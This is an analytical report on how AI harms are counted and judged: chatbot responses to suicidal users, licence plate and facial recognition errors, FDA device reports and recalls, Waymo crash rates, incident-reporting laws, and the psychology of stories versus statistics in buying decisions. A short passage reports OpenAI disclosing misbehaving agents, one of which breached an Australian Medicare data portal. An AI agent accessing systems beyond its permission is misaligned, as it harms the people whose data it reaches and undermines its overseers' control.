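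In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) looked for US cases of chatbots encouraging, or failing to discourage, suicide or self-harm. The OECD monitor had eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and articles about the problem in general, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The AI Incident Database instead undercounted harmful events, because a single entry could cover thousands of users. Its 12 matching entries for 2025 represented somewhere between 10,014 and 110,025 events.

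Mengesha and colleagues propose estimating harm and exposure separately instead of relying on raw counts. Their method has three steps:

1. Write a precise question that states who is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which harmful event to count, and over what period.
2. Estimate the amount of harm and the amount of exposure in two periods, using the best data available. Incident databases provide only a lower limit for the harm.
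3. Divide harm by exposure in each period, and classify the result by how both exposure and harm per exposure have changed.

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per exposure rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per exposure falling | Mitigating | Receding |

If the data are too poor to show a direction, the answer is "unclassifiable".

Mengesha and colleagues tried this on conversations in which people in the United States seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its users each week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied that share to users of all the main chatbots and used OpenAI's published tests to estimate how often a chatbot would respond badly.

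| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% |

Harmful conversations rose by about two-thirds, but exposure tripled, so the harmful share fell by almost half. The trend is therefore classified as "mitigating", even though more people came to harm. After allowing for uncertainty in their estimates, the researchers put the probability of "mitigating" at 59%, "unclassifiable" at 32% and "escalating" at 10%.

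The example illustrates why exposure matters better than it measures this harm, because nobody observed the harmful conversations. Mengesha and colleagues multiplied the exposure by assumed failure rates of 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% after that. The whole improvement therefore comes from OpenAI's tests of its own models. Those tests used what OpenAI called challenging conversations, so 60% is probably too high for ordinary ones. The method's main advantage is that an error affecting both years equally would not change the trend. But the trend would be wrong if the new models improved more on the tests than in real use.

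The method produced no results for cyberattacks or deepfake scams because the researchers couldn't estimate the exposure. Attackers don't announce their attempts, and failed attacks usually go unreported.

### Wrongful stops and arrests

A list of cases is more useful when it covers a single kind of tool, because the same causes begin to recur. The Institute for Justice gave a figure of 27 wrongful stops and arrests involving fixed license plate readers in its article of July 2026, but the list on the same page had grown to 37 entries by November. Four causes appear repeatedly:

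- The camera confuses similar characters. In Tennessee it read the letter O as a zero, and police held two grandparents at gunpoint while their three-year-old granddaughter watched from the car.
- Nobody removes a recovered car from the hot list. This happened with rental cars in California in 2018 and South Carolina in 2022, and it is the fault behind the 161 false alerts in Los Angeles.
- Officers put the wrong plate on the hot list. Police in Colorado repeatedly pulled over three drivers for this reason, in cases dated between August 2025 and April 2026.
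- Officers wrongly connect a car in the camera's records with a crime.

Wrongly connecting a car with a crime seems to have had the worst consequences. The four longest jail stays on the list lasted from 12 to about 30 days, with no misread plate reported in any of those cases. In San Diego, officers were looking for a red Alfa Romeo whose plate they didn't know. Flock's software, which can also search by make, model and colour, found a different red Alfa Romeo five miles from the crime. Police arrested all three people in it, and one spent nearly a month in jail.

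Roseville's alert audit covered only matches with the hot list, so a similar audit would not have counted the San Diego case. One true case is enough to reveal an unexpected kind of failure, and a police chief who has read the list of failures knows to check how officers use the search function as well.

The list can't show how often these incidents happen. Eleven of the 37 entries date from the first nine months of 2026, compared with six in all of 2025. The increase could reflect more police mistakes, more cameras or more interest from reporters. The institute's lawsuits over plate readers also give it a reason to look for cases. One entry counts the whole set of Roseville alerts as a single incident, although it isn't a wrongful stop.

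Oak Park, Illinois, is the only place the institute found that regularly publishes its errors. In a typical reporting period, at least a third of the traffic stops that followed a Flock alert ended with police releasing the driver because of a problem with the data. This rate is worrying, but the institute doesn't say how many stops it is based on.

The American Civil Liberties Union keeps a tally of wrongful arrests in which police relied on facial recognition. By April 2026 it had counted more than a dozen, according to the title of the page that Mengesha and colleagues cite. These cases show that a wrong match can lead to an arrest and that this has happened in more than one department. The tally can't give an error rate without the number of searches.

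The tally is probably incomplete too, because a case can appear on it only if the person arrested, their lawyer or a journalist finds out that the name came from software.

### Compulsory reports on medical devices

When the law requires reports, the record doesn't depend on what journalists find interesting. In the United States, manufacturers, importers and hospitals must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when a medical device may have caused a death or serious injury. Manufacturers must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again. Doctors and patients can report problems but don't have to. The reports go into a public database called MAUDE.

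Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined FDA records for 823 AI devices and found only 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. They write that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of these reports, but their table contradicts this. It sorts the reports by product code, an FDA category that can include several devices. The four largest codes have 776 of the 943 reports, or 82%, so four devices can't account for more than that.

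Two product codes account for 63% of the reports. Babic and colleagues identify them as a laboratory machine that recognises microbes and a home blood glucose monitor. They caution that the makers of these products may report problems more diligently than others. Nobody knows how often people used each device, so a device with 300 reports could be safer than one with none.

Many reports also lack basic information.

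| Information missing from the report | AI devices | Devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether a health professional reported it | 73% | 43% |
| Occupation of the person reporting | 30% | 13% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 22% |

The missing locations are mostly a problem with the database, since nine in ten reports on other devices lack them too. They matter more for AI, though, because a program's accuracy can vary from one hospital to another. Some of the other gaps may come from the glucose monitor, which accounts for 275 of the reports and was often used without a doctor's involvement.

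The recorded outcomes are also unreliable. Two reports are classified as deaths, both of glucose monitor users, but the text of each indicates no link between the death and the device.

The bigger problem may be that the reporting form leaves out failures nobody notices. MAUDE grew out of rules for equipment such as stents and hip implants, which can visibly break. A program can overlook tumours in patients unlike those in its training data without visibly malfunctioning, so the staff using it may see nothing to report, even where the law requires them to report errors.

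Researchers also struggle to find the relevant records. Ong, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*, looked at 20 databases worldwide and found that most don't mark which devices use AI. The FDA keeps a separate list of AI devices, but the researchers doubted whether some of them belonged on it. The researchers had to search by product name, work through related product codes and then read the reports themselves, because automatic text analysis wasn't accurate enough.

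Even perfect incident reports can't give an error rate without a denominator. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, suggests three for healthcare: the program's outputs, clinicians' decisions in response to those outputs, or patient visits during which the program was running. A single hospital stay can involve hundreds of outputs, so the choice could change the error rate a hundredfold. Santoro thinks hospitals could count the decisions if their record systems logged them, but most systems don't.

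### Recalls and missing clinical studies

A recall is stronger evidence of a fault than a single report, because somebody has judged the problem serious enough to act on. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. They examined whether devices with a published clinical performance study were less likely to be recalled.

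| Clinical study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |
| All devices | 903 | 43 (4.8%) |

Devices without a study were recalled three times as often as devices with one, a gap that would rarely arise by chance. But the devices also differed in other ways. Those that combined software with hardware had a recall rate of 12.1%, compared with 2.1% for software alone, and hardware can fail for reasons unrelated to AI.

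Ren and colleagues used a statistical model to adjust for such differences. For a typical radiology device that combines software and hardware and has no safety reports, they estimated the chance of a recall within a year at 3.7% with a study (95% range 1.2% to 12.7%) and 4.9% without one (95% range 1.6% to 16.8%). The two ranges largely overlap.

The paper's conclusion concerns the 180 devices with missing information, whose adjusted risk of recall at any given time was 1.39 times that of devices with a study, with a range from 0.84 to 3.52. That range includes no difference, but the researchers counted the result as evidence of higher risk because they required only an 80% probability that the risk was higher. Their model is also designed to shrink weak effects towards zero, so the true difference may be larger than the estimate. Hospitals still have good reason to ask for a clinical study,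 but these data don't show that having one prevents recalls.

Ren and colleagues also searched MAUDE and safety notices from 18 European countries, and found no report in either for 826 of the 903 devices. Twenty-two of those 826 were among the 43 devices that were recalled, so a hospital that took a lack of reports as reassurance would have had no warning about roughly half of the recalled devices.

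Recalls were much more common among devices with a report, affecting 21 of 77 (27%). That figure overstates how useful the reports are as a warning, because manufacturers issue safety notices to announce corrective action, and some notices may have been part of the recall itself.

### Driverless cars and crashes per mile

The US road safety regulator has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles since 2021, but calculating a crash rate also requires the miles driven. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, publishes its miles voluntarily. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), notes that other companies don't. IIHS identified 50 significant crashes involving Cruise vehicles and ten involving Zoox vehicles but couldn't calculate a rate for either company. Santoro calls automated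 vehicles the one field of AI where the denominator problem largely doesn't exist, because anyone can divide crashes by miles, but in practice this is possible only for Waymo.

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with those average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities.

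| Type of crash | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 1,023 | about 182 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 437 | about 79 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% fewer |

The company estimates the human figure for injuries as follows:

1. It takes crashes from police records and divides them by the miles people drove in passenger vehicles in each city, leaving out freeways.
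2. It gives more weight to the parts of the city where its own cars drive most.
3. It raises the result to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to police.

The allowance for unreported crashes raises the human rate by nearly half. Without it, Waymo would have 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers instead of 82%. Some allowance is clearly fair, because Waymo must report every crash with an alleged injury and most drivers have no such duty.

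The weighting by area matters more. IIHS researchers also calculated human crash rates for whole urban areas from 2021 to 2024. The table shows both sets of rates, with the IIHS rates raised by the same allowance for unreported crashes.

| Injury crashes per million miles, human drivers | Waymo's estimate | IIHS figures, adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.96 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 2.54 |
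| Austin | 3.25 | 2.09 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 1.87 |

The estimates for Phoenix and Los Angeles are nearly identical, but Waymo's figure for San Francisco is more than three times the institute's. The institute's figure includes Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo's gives more weight to the places where its taxis operate. Waymo's choice is reasonable for judging whether a robotaxi is safer than a human driver on the same streets. However, the San Francisco area accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles but more than half of the injury crashes that human drivers would supposedly have had, so the headline figure depends heavily on a model of where crashes happen in one city.

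The overall finding holds under a much harsher comparison. Waymo would have about 71% fewer injury crashes with the lower figure for San Francisco, and still about 57% fewer without any allowance for unreported crashes. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that dividing by miles fixes the main weakness of raw counts, but the result still depends on the benchmark, the roads and the driving conditions.

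### An independent check on Waymo's figures

Another difficulty is that automated vehicle companies had to report bumps that most drivers would ignore. To address this, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in the institute's study *Rise of the machines*, read the descriptions of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They judged that 22% would have been reported, including the doubtful cases.

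Waymo cars without a human driver were involved in 64 crashes that qualified for the comparison with human drivers, over about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas (95% range: 60% to 75%). The breakdown suggests that fewer than one in five of Waymo's driverless crashes qualified, which would put the total at roughly 350, or about seven per million miles. Comparing that total rate with the human rate of 4.06 would make Waymo appear to crash more often than people do.

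Judging which crashes are reportable is subjective, as Teoh and colleagues acknowledge. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) repeated the classification with a language model and written rules. On comparable crashes, the model classified 26.8% as reportable, compared with the researchers' 21.6%. If Waymo's count rose in the same proportion, its crash rate would be about 61% lower than that of human drivers.

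Both analyses rely on descriptions that the operators wrote. For 26 crashes, the recorded point of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle. The language model, which processed only the descriptions, classified just seven of the 26 that way. This is a good reason to use the recorded facts of a crash where they exist, though it doesn't prove that companies mislead the regulator.

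Empty cars make the injury figures look better. A driverless taxi between customers has nobody inside to get hurt, and 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the institute's study were empty. Jang found that 28% of the more severe crashes of driverless vehicles caused an injury, compared with 66% for human drivers. The share was 44% for occupied driverless vehicles, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Empty cars don't explain why Waymo has fewer crashes. Teoh and colleagues add that having fewer people at risk may be a real benefit, unless empty taxis add a lot of traffic.

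The comparison is also with the average for all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. That is the right comparison if robotaxis replace typical drivers, but a careful, sober driver will be safer than average. The institute's results cover one company's cars on city streets, so they aren't evidence about another company's cars or about freeways.

According to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026), Waymo describes its robotaxis as "more than 10 times safer than the average human driver." The multiple depends on which crashes are counted. By Waymo's figures, human drivers have about 19 times as many crashes with serious injuries or deaths per mile as the robotaxis, but between five and six times as many injury crashes. On the institute's measure of crashes worth reporting to police, human drivers have about three times as many.

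Deaths are too rare for the institute's data to support a strong conclusion about them. Human drivers had about one fatal crash per 45 million miles. Waymo had none in 50 million miles, but a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had about a one in three chance of the same result.

Serious injuries can be just as hard to compare. Miller, who writes the newsletter *Changing Lanes*, quotes a report by Impact NYC that found fewer injury crashes for Waymo than for New York's taxis and other for-hire cars but a "significantly higher" rate of serious ones. He says the finding is wrong. Such a comparison has to define serious injury the same way for both groups, and Teoh and colleagues warn that the companies' reports use a different injury scale from police records. Waymo's total includes only about three serious crashes, so moving one or two crashes into or out of that category would change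 its rate a lot.

For companies that don't publish how many miles their cars drive, Jang compared the types of crash instead of the rate. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which a car turned across another's path made up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers. In the more severe rear-end collisions, driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit from behind. Comparing crash types is useful for finding weaknesses, but it can't show whether a company's cars crash too often. At least 79% of the driverless crashes in the comparison were Waymo's, so the results mostly describe Waymo's cars.

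Changes in reporting rules can also look like changes in safety. In June 2025 the regulator raised its damage threshold, so companies no longer have to report many of the smallest collisions. The number of reports could fall sharply even if the cars hit things as often as before.

### What developers disclose and what the law requires

Developers often know more about their systems' failures than journalists do, but McGregor explains that they have a strong reason not to disclose them. A detailed written account of how a product harmed someone is the kind of evidence that person's lawyer would want. Many companies therefore collect complaints and bug reports without calling them incidents.

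OpenAI had published 19 cases of its AI agents misbehaving by mid-October 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Agents are systems that carry out tasks largely by themselves. Most of the cases dated from May or June, which could mean that the agents behaved worse in those months or that OpenAI monitored them more closely. The company also chose which cases to publish, and without the total number of tasks the agents carried out, the 19 cases don't give an error rate. A competitor that published nothing would appear to have a better record even if its agents were no safer.

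One of OpenAI's agents breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026, but the government didn't learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor. A list of June's incidents compiled in July would have missed the case, even though it involved a well-known company and a government system.

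No law specifically about AI incidents required OpenAI to tell Australia. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found such laws only in the European Union, California and New York, and New York's takes effect in 2027. The two state laws apply to a few leading developers and cover only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a system. Neither requires anyone to make the reports public.

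The EU's AI Act covers more systems. Companies that provide or use "high-risk" AI must report serious incidents to national authorities, and providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report them to the EU's AI Office. But the definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would consider serious, and the authorities have no duty to combine or publish the reports they receive.

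In April 2026, Santoro said the Act's reporting rules would take effect in August 2026. But the European Commission had proposed in November 2025 to postpone the rules for high-risk systems, so a company needs to check which date applies to its product.

A bill in the US Congress, H.R. 9333, would define kinds of AI incident and create a route to federal reporting. McGregor expects a political fight over its terms and thresholds. He advises governments to begin with security incidents, because they already have systems for reporting these and there is more agreement about them.

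## How stories of success and failure affect adoption

A true story about one arrest contains almost no information about a tool's error rate, but it may still persuade someone to buy the tool. Psychologists have studied for decades whether stories or statistics are more persuasive, and the answer depends partly on what is at stake. There is much less evidence about how either affects the police chiefs and hospital managers who choose AI tools.

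### Experiments on stories and statistics

In a typical experiment, one group reads a message supported by a story about one person, another group reads the same message supported by statistics, and the researchers compare the two groups' opinions. Allen and Preiss (1997) combined 15 such studies in *Comparing the Persuasiveness of Narrative and Statistical Evidence Using Meta-Analysis* and found a small advantage for statistics. Zebregs and colleagues (2015), in *The Differential Impact of Statistical and Narrative Evidence*, found that statistics had more effect on what people believed, while stories had more effect on what they intended to do.

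Freling, Yang and colleagues (2020) tried to explain the mixed results in *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts*, a meta-analysis of 61 papers. They found that stories are more persuasive than statistics when people are emotionally engaged, for example because the threat is severe, the subject is health, or the decision affects them personally, and that statistics are more persuasive when the threat is mild, the subject isn't health, or the decision affects somebody else.

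It's unclear which result applies to a hospital manager buying a sepsis alarm, because the subject is health and the threat is severe, but the patients are other people. A police chief choosing plate readers to find stolen cars may be fairly detached, but much less so a week after a child's abduction. Freling and colleagues compared messages rather than purchases, so applying their result to either buyer is a guess.

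A buyer who dismisses anecdotes but accepts any percentage can still be badly misled, for example by Flock's claim to help solve 10% of reported crime or the Metropolitan Police's false alert rate of 0.0003%.

Warning people that a story is unusual may not reduce its influence much. In *Insensitivity to Sample Bias*, Hamill, Wilson and Nisbett (1980) showed participants an interview with a supposed prison guard who seemed either humane or brutal. The interview changed participants' opinions of prison guards in general, even when the researchers had told them that this guard was not typical. A vendor's disclaimer that "results may vary" could well have as little effect.

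Showing success rates in a simple picture seems to be more useful than only stating them. Fagerlin, Wang and Ubel (2005), in *Reducing the Influence of Anecdotal Reasoning on People's Health Care Decisions*, asked people to imagine choosing between two heart treatments, one with a higher success rate. Everyone saw the rates, but the mix of patients' stories varied. Fewer people chose the better treatment when the stories made the two look equally successful. The stories mattered much less when a picture showed how many patients out of 100 each treatment cured.

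### Whether people ignore base rates

The best-known experiment on base rates comes from *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973), by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They gave participants short personality sketches, supposedly drawn from a set of 100 engineers and lawyers. They told one group that 30 of the 100 were engineers and the other that 70 were. Participants then judged how likely each sketch was to describe an engineer.

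The average answers were 50% in the first group and 55% in the second. By Bayes' formula, if a sketch justifies an answer of 50% in the first group, the same sketch justifies about 84% in the second. Participants used the base rate correctly when they had no sketch, but even a sketch with no useful information about the man's job pulled their answers towards 50%.

Doctors made a similar mistake. In 1978, Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys asked 60 students and doctors at Harvard's teaching hospitals how likely a person who tests positive is to have a disease, if the disease affects one person in 1,000 and the test has a false positive rate of 5%. This probability, the test's precision, is about 2%, assuming the test catches every case. Only 11 of the 60 got this right, and the most common answer was 95%.

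Koehler (1996) reviewed the later research in *The Base Rate Fallacy Reconsidered* and concluded that psychologists had overstated the problem. People rarely ignore base rates completely. Even Kahneman and Tversky's participants moved their answers by five points. People use base rates more when they have learned them from experience or can see that someone chose the case at random.

The wording of the problem also makes a large difference. When Cosmides and Tooby (1996) rewrote the Harvard problem with counts of people instead of percentages, 76% of their participants solved it, an unusually high share. In a meta-analysis of 35 papers, McDowell and Jacobs (2017) found that counts raised the share of correct answers from about 4% to 24%.

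Koehler also questioned whether the textbook answer is always right, because real base rates are often uncertain or out of date. An officer who gets a plate alert at 3 a.m. beside a yard known for stolen cars shouldn't use the citywide average. That objection applies less to a buyer, who is choosing a tool for the whole city and needs the average.

If Koehler is right about experience, the people who handle alerts should judge a tool's precision better than the people who buy it. Roseville fits this pattern, since its dispatchers saw a photograph with every alert and its police complained to Flock for years. But learning from experience requires finding out which alerts were wrong, and New York officers who find an empty street after a gunshot alert don't learn whether there was a gunshot.

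### How hospitals decide

The most useful evidence on hospitals comes from *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025), which analysed answers from 2,425 hospitals to a national survey for 2023. Of these hospitals, 65% used predictive models, and most of those got them from their electronic records supplier. Of the hospitals with models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own patients' data and 44% had tested them for bias.

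About a quarter of all the hospitals (65% × 39%) were therefore using predictive models they had not tested for accuracy locally. Local testing matters because a model can perform worse at a hospital than its vendor reports. The Epic sepsis model's AUC at Michigan, for example, was well below the one on Epic's information sheet.

Federal figures for 2024 were better. About 82% of hospitals that used predictive AI reported checking it for accuracy, and 74% reported checking it for bias. Neither survey measured how good the checks were. A hospital that looked only at the model's alerts could truthfully say it had evaluated the model without learning anything about the cases the model missed.

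In the 2023 survey, hospitals were more likely to test models if they had high operating margins, belonged to a larger health system or built their own models. This suggests that money and expertise matter, but it doesn't show that hospitals that didn't test relied on success stories. They may have trusted the supplier, read a published study, or switched on a feature that came with software they already had.

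Hospitals' own reports of success are a weak substitute for testing. *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Poon et al., 2025) surveyed 43 US health systems. All were at least working on adopting AI scribes, and 53% reported a high degree of success with AI for clinical documentation. The respondents judged success for themselves, and METR's trial showed that people can believe a tool is saving them time when it is slowing them down.

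### How police forces decide

The United States has about 18,000 law enforcement agencies, which mostly choose their own technology. Around half of local police departments have fewer than ten full-time officers, and most departments that small can't employ someone who knows how to evaluate software.

Small departments also have too little data to measure a tool's precision well. Measuring it to within about ten percentage points takes roughly 100 alerts. A town with two alerts a week would need a year to collect that many, and by then it might have to renew the contract. Fifty such towns could collect 100 alerts in a week if they pooled their records, although their average precision might not apply to a town with unusual camera positions.

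Strom (2017) led a national survey of police technology for the US Justice Department, published as *Research on the Impact of Technology on Policing Strategy in the 21st Century*. The survey found little connection between the technology agencies adopted and their policing strategies. Strom's team suggested that many agencies choose technology ad hoc, but this was their interpretation, since the survey didn't follow individual purchases.

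England and Wales have only 43 territorial forces, but the biometrics commissioner there, William Webster, sees a similar problem. Police Professional's *Police buying biometric technology 'without understanding it'* (2026) reports that he knows of forces buying powerful technology without fully understanding it, though he doesn't say how many. A 2022 survey by his office found no evidence that forces used the police's standard decision-making model when buying surveillance cameras. The survey is old and covers cameras in public places, not AI in particular.

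Webster supports a government plan to centralise buying. According to Biometric Update's *UK BSCC notes police biometrics procurement issues, welcomes centralization*, the reforms could help forces understand what they are buying. One careful evaluation could then serve the whole country, but a bad decision would affect every force.

Success stories reach the people who make these decisions. In *Law enforcement use of biometrics facial recognition*, a consultation on new rules, the British government mentions hearing "many examples of successes" from police. It also heard from academics, regulators and civil society groups, so it's unclear how much the police examples influenced it. Flock gave its figure for solved crimes to New Mexico's legislators. Vendors presumably keep producing such material because they think it persuades people, but that doesn't prove it does.

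No study appears to have isolated the effect of success stories on purchases of AI tools. The experiments measure persuasion, mostly among people who aren't buying anything, and the surveys measure what organisations bought or tested. The claim that anecdotes cause bad purchases is a plausible inference from these two kinds of evidence, but price, grants, pressure to do something about crime and the example of neighbouring police forces could all matter more.

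Researchers could test fairly cheaply whether error counts make managers less swayed by success stories. They could describe the same fictional tool to several hundred police or hospital managers and choose at random who gets three success stories, who gets the counts of correct alerts, false positives and misses, and who gets both. If the managers who got both made nearly the same choices as those who got only the stories, the counts would be doing little to reduce the stories' influence.

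### From purchase to expansion

Once an organisation starts using a tool, it can produce its own success stories. Police can easily count arrests that followed an alert, and the total keeps growing even if the tool doesn't improve. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) begins by crediting the technology with helping to catch "thousands of dangerous criminals every year". It also promises tough safeguards and an independent watchdog, so the government is using the successes to justify the technology while accepting that it needs more control.

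Police use of facial recognition on stored images is growing. Officers search a database of police photographs for faces similar to one in a picture from a crime scene, such as a frame from a security camera. Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* puts the number of searches at about 250,000 in 2024. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026) gives 291,341 for the year to March 2026, from a report by the police inspectorate for England and Wales.

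About 74% of those searches returned at least one possible match. This figure shows only how often the software found a face similar enough to list, though it could easily be mistaken for a success rate. The right person may not have been in the database at all. To calculate precision, police would have to record which candidates later turned out to be the person in the picture.

Officials sometimes decide against expanding a tool despite favourable figures. Denver's mayor credited licence plate readers with helping to cut car theft by 40%, but the city council rejected a larger contract in May 2025. Council members were worried about privacy and about federal immigration authorities getting the data.

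### When officers treat a match as proof

Investigators are supposed to treat a facial recognition match as a lead and check it against other evidence. CaraComp reports that inspectors found cases in which officers relied on a possible match without enough further checks. Police also failed to record some of their searches, so a person could become a suspect without any record of why.

The government had asked for the inspection after tests found that the search software was biased. According to *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55*, the police were confident at the time that their training and working practices protected the public from this bias. The inspectors' findings are good evidence that those safeguards sometimes failed, but they don't show how often, and the missing records would make that hard to work out.

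Even a low failure rate would affect many people. About 216,000 of the searches returned a possible match. If one in 1,000 of those had led officers to treat the wrong person as a suspect, officers would have made that mistake more than 200 times in the year. The one in 1,000 is a made-up rate, and better records would let police calculate the real one.

Britain's data protection regulator has looked at the same practices. Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* quotes its conclusion that forces met the expected standards in some areas but "compliance remains inconsistent overall". The regulator wants better training, clearer roles and better records of the images police use.

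An arrest near Jacksonville, Florida, shows how a weak facial recognition match can come to look like a strong case. Police in Jacksonville Beach were looking for a man who had tried to lure a child at a restaurant. The Jacksonville sheriff's software gave a 93% match with a man who lived in Fort Myers, on the other side of the state. Two witnesses then picked him out of a set of photographs. Officers arrested him in August 2024, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

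The 93% score measured how similar the two faces were, not the chance that they belonged to the same man. The witnesses' identifications were weaker evidence than they seemed, because the software had searched a large database for somebody who looked like the man in the video, and a witness is likely to pick an innocent lookalike by mistake. Phone records, bank payments or a work schedule would have been much better evidence, since those don't depend on what a person looks like.

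*The problem(s) with facial recognition* (Seary, 2026) describes how Kimberlee Williams spent six months in prison after investigators in Maryland matched her face to someone committing cheque fraud and didn't investigate further. Williams had evidence that she was somewhere else, and one of the cheques carried evidence pointing to one of the real culprits. The police didn't tell the courts that the identification came from software.

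These cases show which steps police could change. Investigators could look for evidence unrelated to appearance before they arrest anyone, and they could tell the court how they got the suspect's name. The cases are not enough to establish how often a match leads to a wrongful arrest.

Statistics about failure can be as vivid as stories and as hard to interpret. Research cited by CaraComp compared one leading system's false positive rates for two groups: men from Eastern Europe between the ages of 35 and 50, and women from West Africa older than 65. The women's rate was 358 times the men's. The gap is a serious fault whatever the underlying rates are, but the number of people it harms depends on those rates. If the rate for the men is one in a million, the rate for the women is about one in 2,800. If the rate for the men is one in 1,000, more than a third of the women would get a false match.

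### Why organisations stop using a tool

NPR counted at least 30 American towns and cities that switched off their Flock cameras or cancelled their contracts between the start of 2025 and early 2026. That was less than half a percent of Flock's roughly 7,000 police customers, though news reports often describe the departures as a wave. More places have left since.

Worries about privacy and control of the data seem to have driven most of the best-known early cancellations:

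- Austin, Texas, let its programme lapse in mid-2025 after residents objected to mass surveillance and to the possible use of the data for immigration enforcement.
- Evanston, Illinois, ended its contract that August, after a state audit found that Flock had given federal border officers access to data from Illinois cameras.
- Oak Park, Illinois, cancelled in the same month, also amid concern about who could search its data.
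- Cambridge, Massachusetts, ended its contract in December 2025 after Flock installed two cameras without the city's knowledge.

The audit that mattered in Evanston examined who had searched the data, not whether the alerts were correct. Oak Park is the only one of the four known to have regularly published figures on its errors. Those figures may have influenced the village's decision, but their effect is hard to separate from that of the argument over privacy.

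The public debate about Flock probably influenced the Los Angeles police's decision to leave the company more than false alerts did. The police left just after an audit of their plate readers, but the false alerts in it came from Axon's cameras, and the debate about Flock had started well before the audit.

Four or five prominent cases can't show why all the cities that cancelled did so. To find out, someone would have to read the council minutes for every cancellation and for a sample of renewals, because councils that renewed may have heard the same complaints.

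Chicago's experience with ShotSpotter suggests that even a highly critical audit may have little immediate effect. The city's inspector general reported in August 2021 that the alerts rarely led to evidence of a gun crime, but the city extended the contract the following year. Mayor Brandon Johnson, who had promised during his campaign to end the system's use, switched it off in September 2024.

The campaign against ShotSpotter gained a powerful story in March 2021, when a Chicago officer responding to an alert shot and killed 13-year-old Adam Toledo. People had good reason to ask what happens when police arrive expecting gunfire. But according to prosecutors, a man with Toledo had fired a gun, so the alert was correct. The case is evidence about the danger of the police response, but it doesn't help measure how often the system mistakes fireworks for gunshots.

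False positives can also get a tool switched off when misses don't. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) explains that the University of Michigan's hospital deactivated the Epic sepsis model in April 2020 because the arrival of Covid patients had caused a surge in spurious alerts. Staff couldn't overlook the alerts, but the model's misses were discovered only because researchers reviewed old records, and they published their results over a year later.

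Essex Police came closest to basing its decision on measurement. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) confirms that the force paused its live facial recognition after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias. The force resumed using it after taking expert advice on the test results. The system's sensitivity may still be only about 51%, so others might reasonably have reached a different decision from the same figure.

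### Rejecting a useful tool after one error

People can also give up on a good tool too quickly. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) gave this habit its usual name. In some of its experiments, participants used information from business students' applications to predict how well the students had done. Some participants first saw a statistical model's predictions and how far off each one was. All participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's predictions or a person's.

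Participants who had watched the model perform were less likely to choose it, although it was more accurate than the people it was compared with. Many avoided it even after seeing it outperform a person. They appear to have been more forgiving of human mistakes than of the model's.

In *Understanding Algorithm Aversion*, Prahl and Van Swol (2017) gave people identical advice and varied only whether it was attributed to a computer or a human expert. After one bad piece of advice, people lost more confidence in the computer than in the human expert.

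Later experiments showed that people don't dislike algorithms in general. *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people usually gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. The participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, which probably explains much of the difference from earlier experiments. Experienced professionals gave less weight to the algorithm's advice than lay people did, which made their judgments less accurate.

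Giving people some control over a model also makes them more willing to use it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst and his colleagues let participants adjust the model's predictions slightly. Many more of them agreed to use it, and their predictions improved as a result. A hospital might get a similar benefit by letting doctors overrule an alert, as long as somebody checks whether their changes improve the results.

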